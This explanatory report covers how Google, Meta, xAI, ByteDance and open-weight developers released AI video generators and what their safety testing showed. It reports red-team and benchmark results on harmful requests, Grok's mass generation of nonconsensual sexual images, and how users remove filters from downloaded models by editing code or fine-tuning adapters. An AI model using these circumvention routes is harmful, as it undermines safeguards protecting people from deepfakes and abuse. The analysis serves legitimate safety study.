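Google gave only safety reasons, though it may also have considered that short looping clips would make a modest product. Speed was probably not the main obstacle, because Google had found a way to make good clips in eight steps per network, according to TechRadar's *Google’s new AI lets you turn words into HD videos*. Many video models still need 30 or more.

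### From a waitlist to YouTube

Google announced its next major video model, Veo, in May 2024, three months after OpenAI previewed Sora. It claimed Veo could make high-definition clips more than a minute long, according to the encyclopedia article *Veo (text-to-video model)*. At first people had to join a waitlist. Google released Veo 2 in December 2024, the same month OpenAI began selling Sora. During 2025, Google opened Veo to developers and to paying users of its Gemini chatbot, and added it to YouTube Shorts, its service for short vertical videos. Veo 3 added sound in May 2025, and Veo 3.1 followed in October.

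The Gemini app had 400 million monthly users when Veo 3 came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56*. Google charged for the model instead of offering it to all of them at once, which limited both the company's computing costs and the number of people who could test the model's filters.

Google was less cautious a year later. In May 2026 it launched Gemini Omni Flash, a model that can edit existing videos as well as make new ones. According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), subscribers to any of three paid plans could use it worldwide from the start, in the Gemini app and in Flow, Google's video studio. Adults could also use it for free in the YouTube Create app and in Shorts Remix, which lets people alter someone else's video, for example by adding themselves to it. By contrast, Sora 2 was at first available only to invited iPhone users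 in two countries.

Gemini users could also make an avatar that looked and sounded like them, much like a Sora cameo. Google introduced this feature less than a month after the Sora app closed.

The current model is Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Google launched on 5 November 2026. It makes clips of three to 15 seconds, whereas the previous version stopped at ten. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, sets out the access rules:

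| User | Access in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top plan | Clips of up to 15 seconds in the Gemini app |
| Free users of Flow | Scene direction and step-by-step editing; other features uncertain |
| Free users of Google Vids, a video editor for work | Clips of up to 15 seconds |
| Developers | Through the Gemini developer interface |
| Businesses | Through Google Cloud |

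In the Gemini app these rules are stricter than those for Omni Flash, which subscribers to the cheaper Plus and Pro plans could use from its first day. Oberoi thinks those plans will probably get the new model eventually. Cost is a likely reason for the delay. If Omni relates every part of a clip to every other part, as Sora did, a clip half as long again needs about 2.25 times as much of that work:

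1.5² = 2.25

Google nevertheless cut the price by 30%, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026). The company may have found a cheaper way to run the model, or may be accepting a lower profit to attract customers.

### What Google published about its safety tests

Google has disclosed who approves its video models, which OpenAI did not do for Sora. The *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) describes how the Responsibility and Safety Council, a governance body at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reviews the test results and decides whether to release the model. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes the same procedure. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) is vaguer, mentioning only "ethics and safety reviews" before the release.

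None of the three cards gives the share of harmful requests that got past the filters. They also became less informative over time:

| | Veo 2 | Veo 3 | Gemini Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | December 2024 | 20 May 2025 | May 2026 |
| Date of card | 11 April 2025 | 23 May 2025 | May 2026 |
| Harmful content | "Low violation rates" | Violations found; specific issues fixed before launch | No result |
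| Deepfakes | Possible, but worse than those from specialist tools | Same finding | No result |
| Bias | No result | Tendency towards lighter skin | No result |
| Outside experts | Carried out separate evaluations | Took part in red teaming | Not mentioned |

Google became quicker at publishing model cards. The Veo 2 card came about four months after the model's first release, though in the same month that Google opened the model to paying Gemini users. The Veo 3 card came three days after launch. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, dates the Omni 1.2 Flash card to 5 November 2026, the day the model launched.

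Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* has the fullest account of the tests. While building the model, Google's developers used an automatic classifier to look for violence, hate and sexual content. They ran it on each video together with its prompt, to catch cases such as a user asking for a picture of a pig and the model showing a person from a marginalised group. A separate team then ran its own tests with prompts hidden from the developers, who therefore could not tune the model to pass them. Those tests covered topics including child sexual abuse, harassment, misinformation and deepfakes.

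This is a sensible way to organise the testing, but Google reported only that its measures "effectively reduced" violations, without giving the rate before or after. The company has at least some of these numbers. In the same report, Google says that it prepares internal model cards to document "critical performance and safety metrics", and that these help it decide what to tell the public. OpenAI's Sora 2 card at least shows that the filters missed almost 5% of violent videos in the test.

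Google was more willing to publish figures about quality. For Veo 3.1 Lite, a cheaper model, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that raters preferred its videos in 54.6% of comparisons across 1,000 text prompts. On safety, the company wrote only that the results were no worse than before. Since Google had published no violation rate for Veo 3, on which the Lite version is based, readers can't tell what level of safety Google had maintained.

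The bias test is the only safety test for which the Veo 3 report gives sizes. Google took a list of 140 professions, made 16 videos for each, and sorted the people in them by apparent skin tone, age and gender:

140 × 16 = 2,240 videos

Google found that Veo 3 tended to show lighter skin when the prompt didn't mention race, but it didn't say how often, though it had tested enough videos to give a percentage easily. Its standards for public access had changed a lot since 2022, when unresolved stereotypes were one reason it kept Imagen Video private. This time, it launched the product and passed the findings to its teams for further work. The launch didn't break Google's earlier promise, because that promise concerned a different model and Google kept Veo on its own servers instead of publishing the files.

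#### Deepfakes and fake attacks

Google wrote in the technical report that Veo 3 could turn a picture into "quite good" deepfakes, though they were worse than those made with specialist tools and harder to control, especially the speech. The shorter model card leaves out "quite good". The comparison with specialist tools also understates the risk from a popular product, because someone who would never install a face-swapping program might try making a deepfake in a chatbot they already use.

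Google had other reasons for thinking that misuse would be limited. Veo 3 was bad at writing text, made small mistakes that marked its videos as fake, and tended to produce dramatic, film-like shots, whereas a blackmailer would want footage that looked ordinary. Google wanted to fix all of these weaknesses. A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni*, the new model's product page, advertised the model's handling of text and its ability to build videos from users' reference pictures and voices. Omni 1.2 Flash then brought more natural speech and better lip movements. Google's published 2025 reassurance may no longer apply, and the Omni Flash card includes no new deepfake result to replace it.

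The card does describe one precaution against this danger. Omni Flash can change what a person says in an existing video, but Google restricted that ability at launch while it worked out how to offer it safely. Editing speech would let a user put a false statement into a genuine recording, which may be more convincing than a fully generated scene.

Google also tested whether Veo 3 could fake footage of missile, bomb or radiological attacks that might circulate as real and cause panic. Testers found that it drew missiles, launches and explosions inaccurately, and Google concluded that it lacked the technical accuracy to meaningfully help anyone cause harm. That reasoning works for instructional videos about weapons, which the test also covered, because wrong details make them useless. It is less convincing for hoaxes, because most people have never seen a missile launch up close and would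 not notice the mistakes.

#### An outside test of Veo 3

In the ADL's test of hateful and extremist prompts, Veo 3 refused 10 of 50, a third as many as Sora 2. This is consistent with Google's claim that it had reduced violations, since a filter can catch many more than before and still miss most of a difficult set. But the ADL's prompts fell within an area that Google said it had tested, and Google had launched Veo 3 about three months before the ADL began its test. Google has not published how much hateful content its filters catch, so outsiders can't judge whether the ADL chose unusually hard prompts or the filters were weak.

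### Meta's research models and the Vibes feed

Meta presented its first text-to-video model, Make-A-Video, shortly before Google showed Imagen Video in 2022. According to TechRadar, people could sign up to express interest in Meta's model. This made Meta look more open than Google, though signing up did not itself give anyone access. A year later, *VideoCrafter1* noted that neither company had released its model's code.

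Meta introduced a much stronger system in October 2024 and described it in the paper *Movie Gen* (2024). It could make high-definition clips with matching audio. A later analysis with the same main title, *Movie Gen* (2024), gives the system's size as 30 billion parameters for video and another 13 billion for sound. Meta again treated the model as research and did not open it to the public.

Meta published a test set of 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound, together with the clips that Movie Gen had made from them. Google used these to compare Veo 3 with Movie Gen, and reported that people preferred Veo. A competitor could measure Movie Gen's quality without using it, but nobody outside Meta could test its safety in the same way, because that requires entering new prompts and trying to get past the filters.

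Meta took its first large public step in September 2025, when it announced Vibes, a feed of AI videos, the week before OpenAI launched the Sora app. Vibes was part of the existing Meta AI app, so Meta did not have to build an audience from nothing. Vibes also outlasted Sora, whose closure OpenAI announced in March 2026. At the time, the technology blog Pixel Envy remarked in *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* that Vibes was "apparently still around" and that users were "readily abusing it". The blog gave no examples or figures, so the remark is weak evidence about how well Meta's filters worked.

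Meta then began building its own replacement for its earlier models. In July 2026 it previewed Muse Video, which makes clips with sound, and said creators and Meta AI users would get it soon. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) reports that Muse Video ranked third for text-to-video on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two results. The announcement includes several charts on quality but no safety test results.

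The main safeguard Meta described was Content Seal, an invisible watermark for images that does the same job as Google's SynthID. Meta said Content Seal survives cropping, compression and screenshots, and offered an early version of a tool for detecting it. The company promised to extend the watermark to video "soon".

### The Muse Image feature that Meta withdrew

Meta launched Muse Image, a still-image generator, on 7 July 2026, and within a day it caused a dispute over consent. Meta AI users could type @ and the name of a public Instagram account, and the generator would use that person's photos to make new images. Meta included every adult with a public account unless they opted out. A spokesperson told the New York Times that private accounts and users under 18 were excluded, according to Fox 5 New York's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026).

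The person in the photos received no notice, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). To refuse, people had to learn that the feature existed and find the right setting, possibly after someone had already used their face. Making an account private would also have kept them out, but that would have been a serious drawback for a photographer, shop owner or performer who uses Instagram to find customers.

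#### What the agency and the union objected to

The talent agency Creative Artists Agency (CAA) criticised the feature on 8 July. It told TheWrap that nobody's likeness, voice or creative work should be used without "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). CAA applied this to any third party and to AI models in general, so its demand went much further than removing one button.

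The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected mainly to the lack of a clear opt-in. It called the feature "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment" and said it was unwise to encourage people to make replicas of others without their consent when the dangers were so well known (News Radio 830 KHVH, *New Meta AI App Disabled After Pushback*, 2026). Privacy advocates made similar complaints, including Apar Gupta, director of the Internet Freedom Foundation.

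Meta said in its defence that it had meant to give people "control over whether their public content could be referenced". People who knew about the setting did have that control. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) identifies the underlying disagreement as whether a company may use someone's face until they object or must ask first. With Sora's cameos, OpenAI had chosen to require living people's permission first, though its software did not always enforce that rule.

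#### What Meta switched off

Meta withdrew the feature on Friday, 10 July. It announced the withdrawal in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), timestamped 76 hours and 40 minutes after the original announcement. Meta wrote that the feature had "missed the mark" and did not mention a failed safety test or a legal order. In *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey attribute the reversal to public criticism.

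Meta removed only the ability to tag public Instagram accounts. The other features stayed, according to a News Radio 830 KHVH article, although its headline and opening sentence suggest that Meta disabled the whole generator. People could still use Muse Image in the Meta AI app, apply its effects to Instagram Stories in the United States, and create pictures in WhatsApp in some countries. Meta also kept its plan to offer the generator to advertisers within weeks, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool preps Muse Image for advertisers*.

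The generator also still accepted uploaded photos, and Meta advertised its ability to combine several pictures of people, clothes and places. Someone could presumably get much the same result by saving a stranger's public photo and uploading it. Neither of Meta's two launch posts describes checking whether the person in an uploaded photo has agreed. Removing the tag made misuse less convenient and ended Meta's invitation to use other people's accounts, but it did not establish the rule CAA wanted. Meta also did not explain in its update what would happen to images people had already made.

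PPC Land points out that Meta announced the reversal by adding a note to its original post. Meta also edited the rest of the post to match, so it no longer explains how the feature worked. The note is at least dated and prominent, whereas OpenAI changed its promises about Sora's watermark and teenage feed without flagging them.

### Did owning the platform make a difference?

Google and Meta could have launched video generators earlier, since both had working models and enormous audiences in 2022. But Google did not offer video generation widely until 2025, and Meta kept even Movie Gen as research. Having an audience therefore did not make them rush. It mattered more once they had decided to launch, because they could skip steps that a new app needs. Google, for example, released Omni Flash to subscribers worldwide on the first day, without invitations or a country-by-country rollout.

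A video generator is also under less commercial pressure when it is part of an existing platform. Sora depended on people returning, inviting friends and making videos that others wanted to watch, so OpenAI gave away expensive clips. Google can include video in a subscription that people also buy for its chatbot and storage, so it does not need each user to make 30 videos a day. It can also reserve the newest model in the Gemini app for its highest-paying subscribers. This may explain why video generation survived at Google but not at OpenAI, although Google has not published what the service costs or earns.

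Platform ownership is a weaker explanation for the lack of safety figures. Google gave no violation rates for Veo 2 either, when the model had a much smaller audience. OpenAI, which had a separate app, also disclosed less about its second model than about its first. Google explained its models' faults most frankly when it presented Imagen Video, which it did not release. A company with a product to sell has more to lose from publishing an embarrassing figure, whether the product is in a new app or an existing one.

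Google's ownership of both Veo and YouTube has advantages and dangers for safeguards. Google can add a hidden mark to the videos it generates and check for it in the Gemini app, where many people might ask whether a clip is real. It planned to add the same check to Chrome and Search. YouTube can also search uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled. OpenAI controlled what happened inside Sora but had to rely on other companies to keep its labels on clips that left the app. Google has the same problem when someone posts a Veo clip on TikTok, but it owns YouTube, one of the largest sites where such clips end up.

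The danger is that a platform holding its users' pictures and videos can offer their likenesses to others without asking them. OpenAI started Sora without a library of users' faces, so it had to ask people to record themselves, and could ask for their permission at the same time. Meta had years of Instagram photos sorted by username, and it offered strangers' likenesses without contacting them until the public objected. Google's Shorts Remix also starts from material other people have posted. Google limits it to "eligible" Shorts, but its launch announcement did not explain what makes a video eligible or whether the person in it has to agree.

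## What happened when xAI, Chinese companies and open-weight developers released theirs?

OpenAI and Google built filters to keep sexual content out of their video generators. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead gave users a setting for generating it. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, released a generator that put film stars and studios' characters into realistic scenes, and signed an agreement with Hollywood six months later. Alibaba and other open-weight developers published models that anyone can download, so the developers can't fix the copies people already have.

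### Sexual content from Grok

xAI runs Grok Imagine, the generator it launched in August 2025, on its own servers. It could therefore have filtered out sexual content, as its American rivals tried to do. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe it as nearly unique among leading hosted generators because xAI deliberately let it produce sexual videos. RAINN, an American organisation that fights sexual violence, warned in 2025 that Grok's "spicy" video setting would lead to abuse.

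A company could offer a setting for sexual content that permits scenes with invented adults but blocks uploaded photographs and famous faces. But xAI published no model card for Grok Imagine explaining where it drew the line or how well its filters worked. xAI's image generator was permissive about real people, since it had depicted all 15 famous people in the Tow Center's test.

The evidence of large-scale abuse concerns still images. In 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would follow requests to "remove her clothes" in public on X, Musk's social network. In late December, many more people began using Grok's image editor to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, according to an NBC News report cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

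That is more than two images a second. This was the peak hourly rate, so multiplying it by 24 to get about 186,000 a day would overstate the daily total. The rate also doesn't show how many people were affected, since one person may have appeared in many images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that the images showed children as well as women.

The only measure for video is indirect. In November 2025, before the surge in images, Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for mentions of video models. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the results in forums for sexual AI content. People there were evidently interested in it, but the search didn't measure how many videos they made or whether the people in them had consented.

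NBC News reported that X limited some sexual deepfakes after the backlash, but that Grok would still make them. xAI ran the model itself and could have stopped the abuse, but it first chose to allow sexual content and then restricted only part of what Grok could do.

### Seedance and the Hollywood studios

ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. According to Information Age, the company designed it to give film-makers, advertisers and game developers "director-level control". Users in China made most of the early clips, but these soon spread to Western social media, so American studios and actors saw what the model could do with their work before ByteDance began its global release.

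| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Seedance 2.0 comes out in China |
| By 31 March | Gradual global release begins, with watermarks and copyright filters |
| 31 July | Seedance 2.5 comes out |
| 17 August | ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association announce an agreement |
| 22 October | Twenty studios and directors begin testing a 4K version |
| 16 November | Developers get the 4K version |

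The best-known clip showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Others used Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants (Ars Technica, *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”*, 2026). Disney accused ByteDance of offering "a pirated library" of its characters, and Paramount sent its own letter a day later, according to TechSpot. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' likenesses.

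ByteDance told the BBC that it was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" against the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses, Screen Daily reported. ByteDance should have expected the problem, because OpenAI had faced it with Sora more than four months earlier.

The promise did not satisfy the studios. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents Hollywood's major studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

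Six studios wanted ByteDance to block clips based on their material and to stop training its models on it, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. ByteDance could meet the first demand by adding filters. The second is much harder to meet for a finished model, because a developer can't simply delete a film from it and may have to retrain it.

ByteDance added watermarks and protections for intellectual property before expanding abroad, but only after the first release had caused the damage. By the end of March it was beginning what The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) called a "cautious global rollout". It also put the model into CapCut, its video-editing app, while OpenAI was leaving the market.

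#### The agreement of August 2026

The MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) says it covers AI video and image models in TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut and ByteDance's AI creation service, Dreamina. MPA chief executive Charles Rivkin said the two sides had already worked for several months on "meaningful guardrails" for Seedance and the image model Seedream.

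Some of the safeguards therefore predate the agreement, which also explains why news reports described it differently. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) describes safeguards that ByteDance had added, while Sunil's *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* (2026) describes an agreement to strengthen them.

Knapp reported that the two sides gave no specific details, so outsiders can't tell which characters the filters recognise, how often they fail or whether the studios won any concessions on training. It is also unclear how much the agreement helps actors. The announced framework concerns film and television properties, and the MPA represents studios, which don't own the likenesses of actors such as Tom Cruise.

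#### A test of Seedance 2.5

Users of Seedance 2.5 can supply up to 30 pictures, ten videos and ten sound recordings for a single clip of up to 30 seconds, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). This makes filters that look for names less useful, because users can upload a picture of an actor or character instead of typing the name. The three main features in the announcement are longer clips, more reference material and better editing, none of which is a safeguard.

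In August the film-industry news site Deadline reported that ByteDance's new model, Seedance 2.5, was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* concluded that ByteDance seemed to have kept its promise to improve its protections. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a short summary of Deadline's report, attributes the finding to "research" without naming the researchers or stating how many prompts were tested.

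The number of prompts matters a great deal. Suppose the researchers tried ten and Seedance blocked them all. A filter that lets through 26% of such requests would still do that about once in 20 tests:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 100 prompts, the same calculation would rule out failure rates above about 3%. A convincing test would also include harmless requests, to measure how often the filter wrongly refuses them. The result is good evidence that ByteDance fixed the obvious cases, but not that the filter stops people who reword their requests or upload pictures.

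#### Professionals first

ByteDance first gave the 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to a small group of professionals. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) reports that they were testing it on about 20 works, one of which could appear on satellite television as early as November. DoNews reports that ByteDance opened the version to developers on 16 November, and gives examples of AI-generated shots in two Chinese television dramas, including one of a popular seal. The trial lasted only 25 days, compared with nine months of testing for the first Sora. It looks more like a way to win film-makers as customers than a safety test, though it would also have limited early misuse.

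Kuaishou had already found professional customers for Kling, which it rushed to release in 2024 while Sora was still a preview. It released the full version of Kling 4.0 on 15 October 2026, a week before ByteDance's 4K trial began.

### Why filters do not bind a downloaded model

On a hosted service, the filters run on the company's computers, so a user can try to fool them but can't remove them.

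An open-weight model's filter is normally a separate piece of software, so people who download the model can run it just as well without the filter. When Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in 2022, it included a classifier to block sexual images, but users could turn it off by editing the code. The company also set terms of use but had little hope of enforcing them against people running the model at home.

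Users can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. They often store the result as an adapter, a small file that others can download and combine with the original model. An adapter can add a drawing style, a particular person's face or sexual content that the developer left out. Civitai, the main site for sharing these files, said its users trained 446,000 adapters in 2024.

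A safeguard must therefore be part of the model to have any lasting effect. Developers can remove sexual material from the training data, so that the model never learns to produce it, or use "unlearning", extra training that suppresses an ability the model already has. Enough fine-tuning can undo either safeguard, but both make misuse harder. Kamachee and colleagues cite one unlearning method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content.

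#### Does filtering the training data work?

The best evidence comes from still images. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web data that included sexual material. It filtered out adult content for version 2, released in November 2022, but appears to have stopped doing so for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the adapted models on Civitai tagged for sexual content and found 37,075 based on the first versions, 186 based on version 2 and 19,015 based on SDXL.

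These numbers make the filter look more effective than it was, because version 2 was unpopular for all purposes. Kamachee and colleagues also give the ratio of sexual to ordinary adaptations, which was 0.49 for the first versions and 0.20 for version 2. From this we can estimate the number of ordinary ones:

37,075 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 75,700

186 ÷ 0.20 = 930

The first versions had about 200 times as many sexual adaptations as version 2, but also about 80 times as many ordinary ones. Relative to ordinary adaptations, sexual ones fell about 2.5-fold with version 2.

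Users complained, though, that version 2 could not make sexual images and was poor at celebrities and artists' styles, so the filter may have caused some of the model's unpopularity. If it did, the larger figure is partly a real effect of the filter. It also shows why a developer might not want a filter, since Stability AI made misuse harder and lost many of its users.

Filtering doesn't always work, either. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence, that it had scored and filtered all the training data for its Wan video models for sexual content. Wan still became a favourite of people making sexual videos. Alibaba did not reply to questions from Kamachee and colleagues, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or fine-tuning removed its effect.

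#### What the developers published

Kamachee and colleagues looked for safety information in the English-language reports on ten popular families of open-weight video models. Apart from Alibaba's sentence, none described filtering the training data for sexual content. None mentioned unlearning or a staged release. Only the report on Nvidia's Cosmos described tests for sexual content. No developer reported testing its model after fine-tuning, a common way to misuse such models.

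The developers of another model, CogVideoX, told the team by email that they had filtered data and run tests, but did not explain how. By contrast, OpenAI's system cards gave catch rates for several kinds of harmful video. Open-weight developers have more reason to publish their tests before release, because they can't correct mistakes in the files afterwards. Five of the ten licences prohibited sexual images made without consent.

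They could still release a model in stages, first offering it on their own servers, along with a fine-tuning service, and strengthening it before publishing the files. This would take money and time, which a large company can spare more easily than a university team.

### Which models people use for sexual videos

In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported that it had found about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025 as in 2024, an increase of 26,362%. The increase probably reflects a very low starting number as well as rapid growth, and the figure doesn't show which models offenders used.

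Kamachee and colleagues tried to identify the models behind sexual AI video. They chose ten families of general-purpose models from 2024 or later, each with more than 10,000 downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the previous month. They considered more than 50 websites and online groups, most of which did not let them count results. They settled on three ordinary and three sexual forums on Reddit, along with Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models.

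The team compared each model's share of the sexual results with its share of the ordinary ones. On Reddit, for example, Wan accounted for 40.08% of results in the sexual forums and 15.79% in the others:

40.08 ÷ 15.79 ≈ 2.54

A ratio above 1 means that a model appears disproportionately often in sexual material.

| Model | Mentions on Reddit | Adapted models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
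|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that all four are disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 on every measure. LTX-Video hardly appeared in the sexual forums on Reddit. Even Wan's ratio is close to 1 for Civitai's videos, where it accounted for 94% of the sexual results and 91% of the ordinary ones. The study gives strong evidence that a few models dominate, but weaker evidence that people choose them especially for sexual material.

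The team also gives Grok Imagine a Reddit ratio of 0.58, well below 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. These figures are on a different scale from the main results, where the ratios for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are about 1.83 times as high. Multiplying Grok's ratio by 1.83 gives about 1.06, which means Grok was about as common in the sexual forums as in the ordinary ones. It therefore looks less harmless than it did at 0.58.

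#### Limits of the count

All these numbers are counts of search results, not of people harmed. For legal and ethical reasons, the team did not look for sexual videos made without consent. It assumed that models popular for sexual content in general are also popular for abuse. That assumption is plausible, but the results will include videos of invented people and consenting adults.

Some search results may also have had nothing to do with video models, because "Cosmos" and "mochi", two of the ten model names, are ordinary words. The team covered only English-language sites and left out videos made by animating AI-generated images. The count also excludes private groups, where people may share the worst material.

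#### Sites that distribute the models

Distribution sites are the closest thing to a central control for open-weight models, because they can stop new downloads, though they can't delete copies people already have. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests and Hugging Face's own rules against nonconsensual sexual content.

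This partly supports the objection that safeguards are pointless once a capable model is public, because anyone blocked in one place can go elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues reply that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the tool is hard to find or install. They compare this with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

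The comparison shows that inconvenience can change people's behaviour, but not how much it would reduce sexual deepfakes, since someone looking for a film has a legal substitute and someone who wants to humiliate a classmate does not. The reply is stronger for future models. People will presumably want to move to better generators as they appear, so each new release gives its developer a chance to make abuse harder than it was with the last one.

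### Comparing Seedance with downloadable models

No public test covers all these products, but Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared Seedance 2.0 with three open-weight models in *Multi2AV-Safety*. They prepared 11,024 harmful requests, each combining at least two of text, pictures, sound and video. The requests covered violence, sexual content, illegal activity, hate and politically sensitive material.

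Three experts judged all 32,592 resulting videos. A video counted as harmful if at least two of them said it showed what the request was after. All three agreed on 96% of the videos. Three AI judges agreed on only 62% and missed some harm that depended on picture and sound together, so the team used the human judgments.

| Model | Access | Requests tested | Harmful video, all requests | Harmful video, shared combinations |
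|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | Download | 11,024 | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | Download | 5,024 | 78.8% | 82.1% |
| MiniMax-H3 | Download | 9,324 | 73.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedance 2.0 | Hosted | 11,024 | 34.0% | 32.3% |

The overall percentages aren't strictly comparable, because two of the models did not receive every combination of inputs. The last column, calculated from the team's counts, uses only the three combinations that all four models received. The order stays the same, and the gap between Seedance and the others is still large.

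Seedance returned no video for 3,804 requests. Jiang and colleagues treated these as refusals, though some may have been technical failures. Of the 7,220 videos it did make, 3,750 were harmful:

3,750 ÷ 7,220 ≈ 52%

That is still lower than the rate for any of the open models, so the refusals probably explain only part of the difference. Seedance may have turned some harmful requests into milder scenes, or failed to follow complicated instructions. Its safeguards were also very uneven. Between 6% and 66% of requests produced a harmful video, depending on the combination of inputs.

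The test compared a commercial service that has safeguards with models that people can run without safeguards, so it can't show whether ByteDance trained a safer model or put better filters around it. Jiang and colleagues also used LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman to make some of the input videos, which may have affected how those two models responded. The requests had no category for famous faces or copyrighted characters, so the results provide no evidence about the dispute with Hollywood. The test also left out Sora, Veo, Grok and Kling.

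The team then tested whether filters could have caught the requests before they reached a model. Eight existing filters caught between 9.7% and 71.5%. Several read only text, or only text and pictures, so they missed anything in the sound or video. The filter that caught the most also wrongly flagged 24% of 550 harmless requests. A new filter from Jiang and colleagues caught 86.1% and wrongly flagged 8.6%, but they had trained it to recognise the same categories of disguised request that appear in their test.

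## What have rights holders, courts and lawmakers changed?

Film studios and other rights holders got OpenAI to revise Sora's copyright policy within days of the app's launch, and a court later barred OpenAI from using the name it had given the app's main feature. Lawmakers moved more slowly, and most of the American and European rules on AI video took effect after the app had closed, so they affect Sora's competitors more than Sora.

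| Pressure | Rule before | Rule after | Days from launch to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and game companies | Characters allowed unless the owner objected | OpenAI promised owners control and tightened its filters | 3 (promise) |
| Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate | Dead public figures allowed | King blocked; other estates could opt out | 16 |
| Bryan Cranston and the actors' union | Consent required, but filters failed | Same rule, with stronger filters | 20 |
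| Cameo's lawsuit | Feature called "cameo" | Court barred the name | 52 |
| Critics of Meta's Muse Image | Public Instagram photos usable unless people opted out | Tagging of public accounts removed | 3 |

The court order is the clearest case of cause and effect. In the other cases, the company acknowledged complaints and changed course soon after they were made. This is strong evidence that the complaints led to the changes, though the company may also have had reasons it did not give.

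### From objection to permission

At launch, OpenAI required people's consent before Sora could show them, but it let users generate film and game characters unless the copyright owner objected. Owners could object through a form, but they could not exclude all their work at once. They had to name specific characters or flag particular videos, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). This meant a lot of work for a studio with thousands of characters, and a small publisher might not have known the form existed.

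OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about the policy. They warned their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits if OpenAI kept the policy, Cartoon Brew reported.

On Friday 3 October 2025, three days after the launch, Altman promised rights holders control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to refuse any use. He also offered to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used, and said the same standard would apply to everyone. He gave no date and did not say what would happen if an owner did not respond. If the new system worked like the one for likeness, characters would be blocked unless their owners agreed.

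The film studios' public statement came the following Monday, too late to have prompted his promise, although earlier private complaints may have. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), Charles Rivkin, the Motion Picture Association's chief executive, argued that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing infringement. A better form would not have met that objection, because owners would still have had to do the work.

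Japanese companies went further. CODA (2025), an association that fights piracy of Japanese films, games and comics abroad, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October. It acted for 36 companies, including Studio Ghibli and Square Enix, according to GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission, and that a company can't escape liability by offering to stop when somebody objects. More than three weeks after Altman's post, CODA still described Sora as an opt-out system, so OpenAI had not made the new rule clear to some of the owners it most affected.

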